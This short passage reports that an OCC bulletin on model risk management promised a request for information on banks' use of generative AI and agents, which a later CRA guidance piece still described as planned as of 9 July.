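The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of generative AI and agents "in the near future". As of 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.
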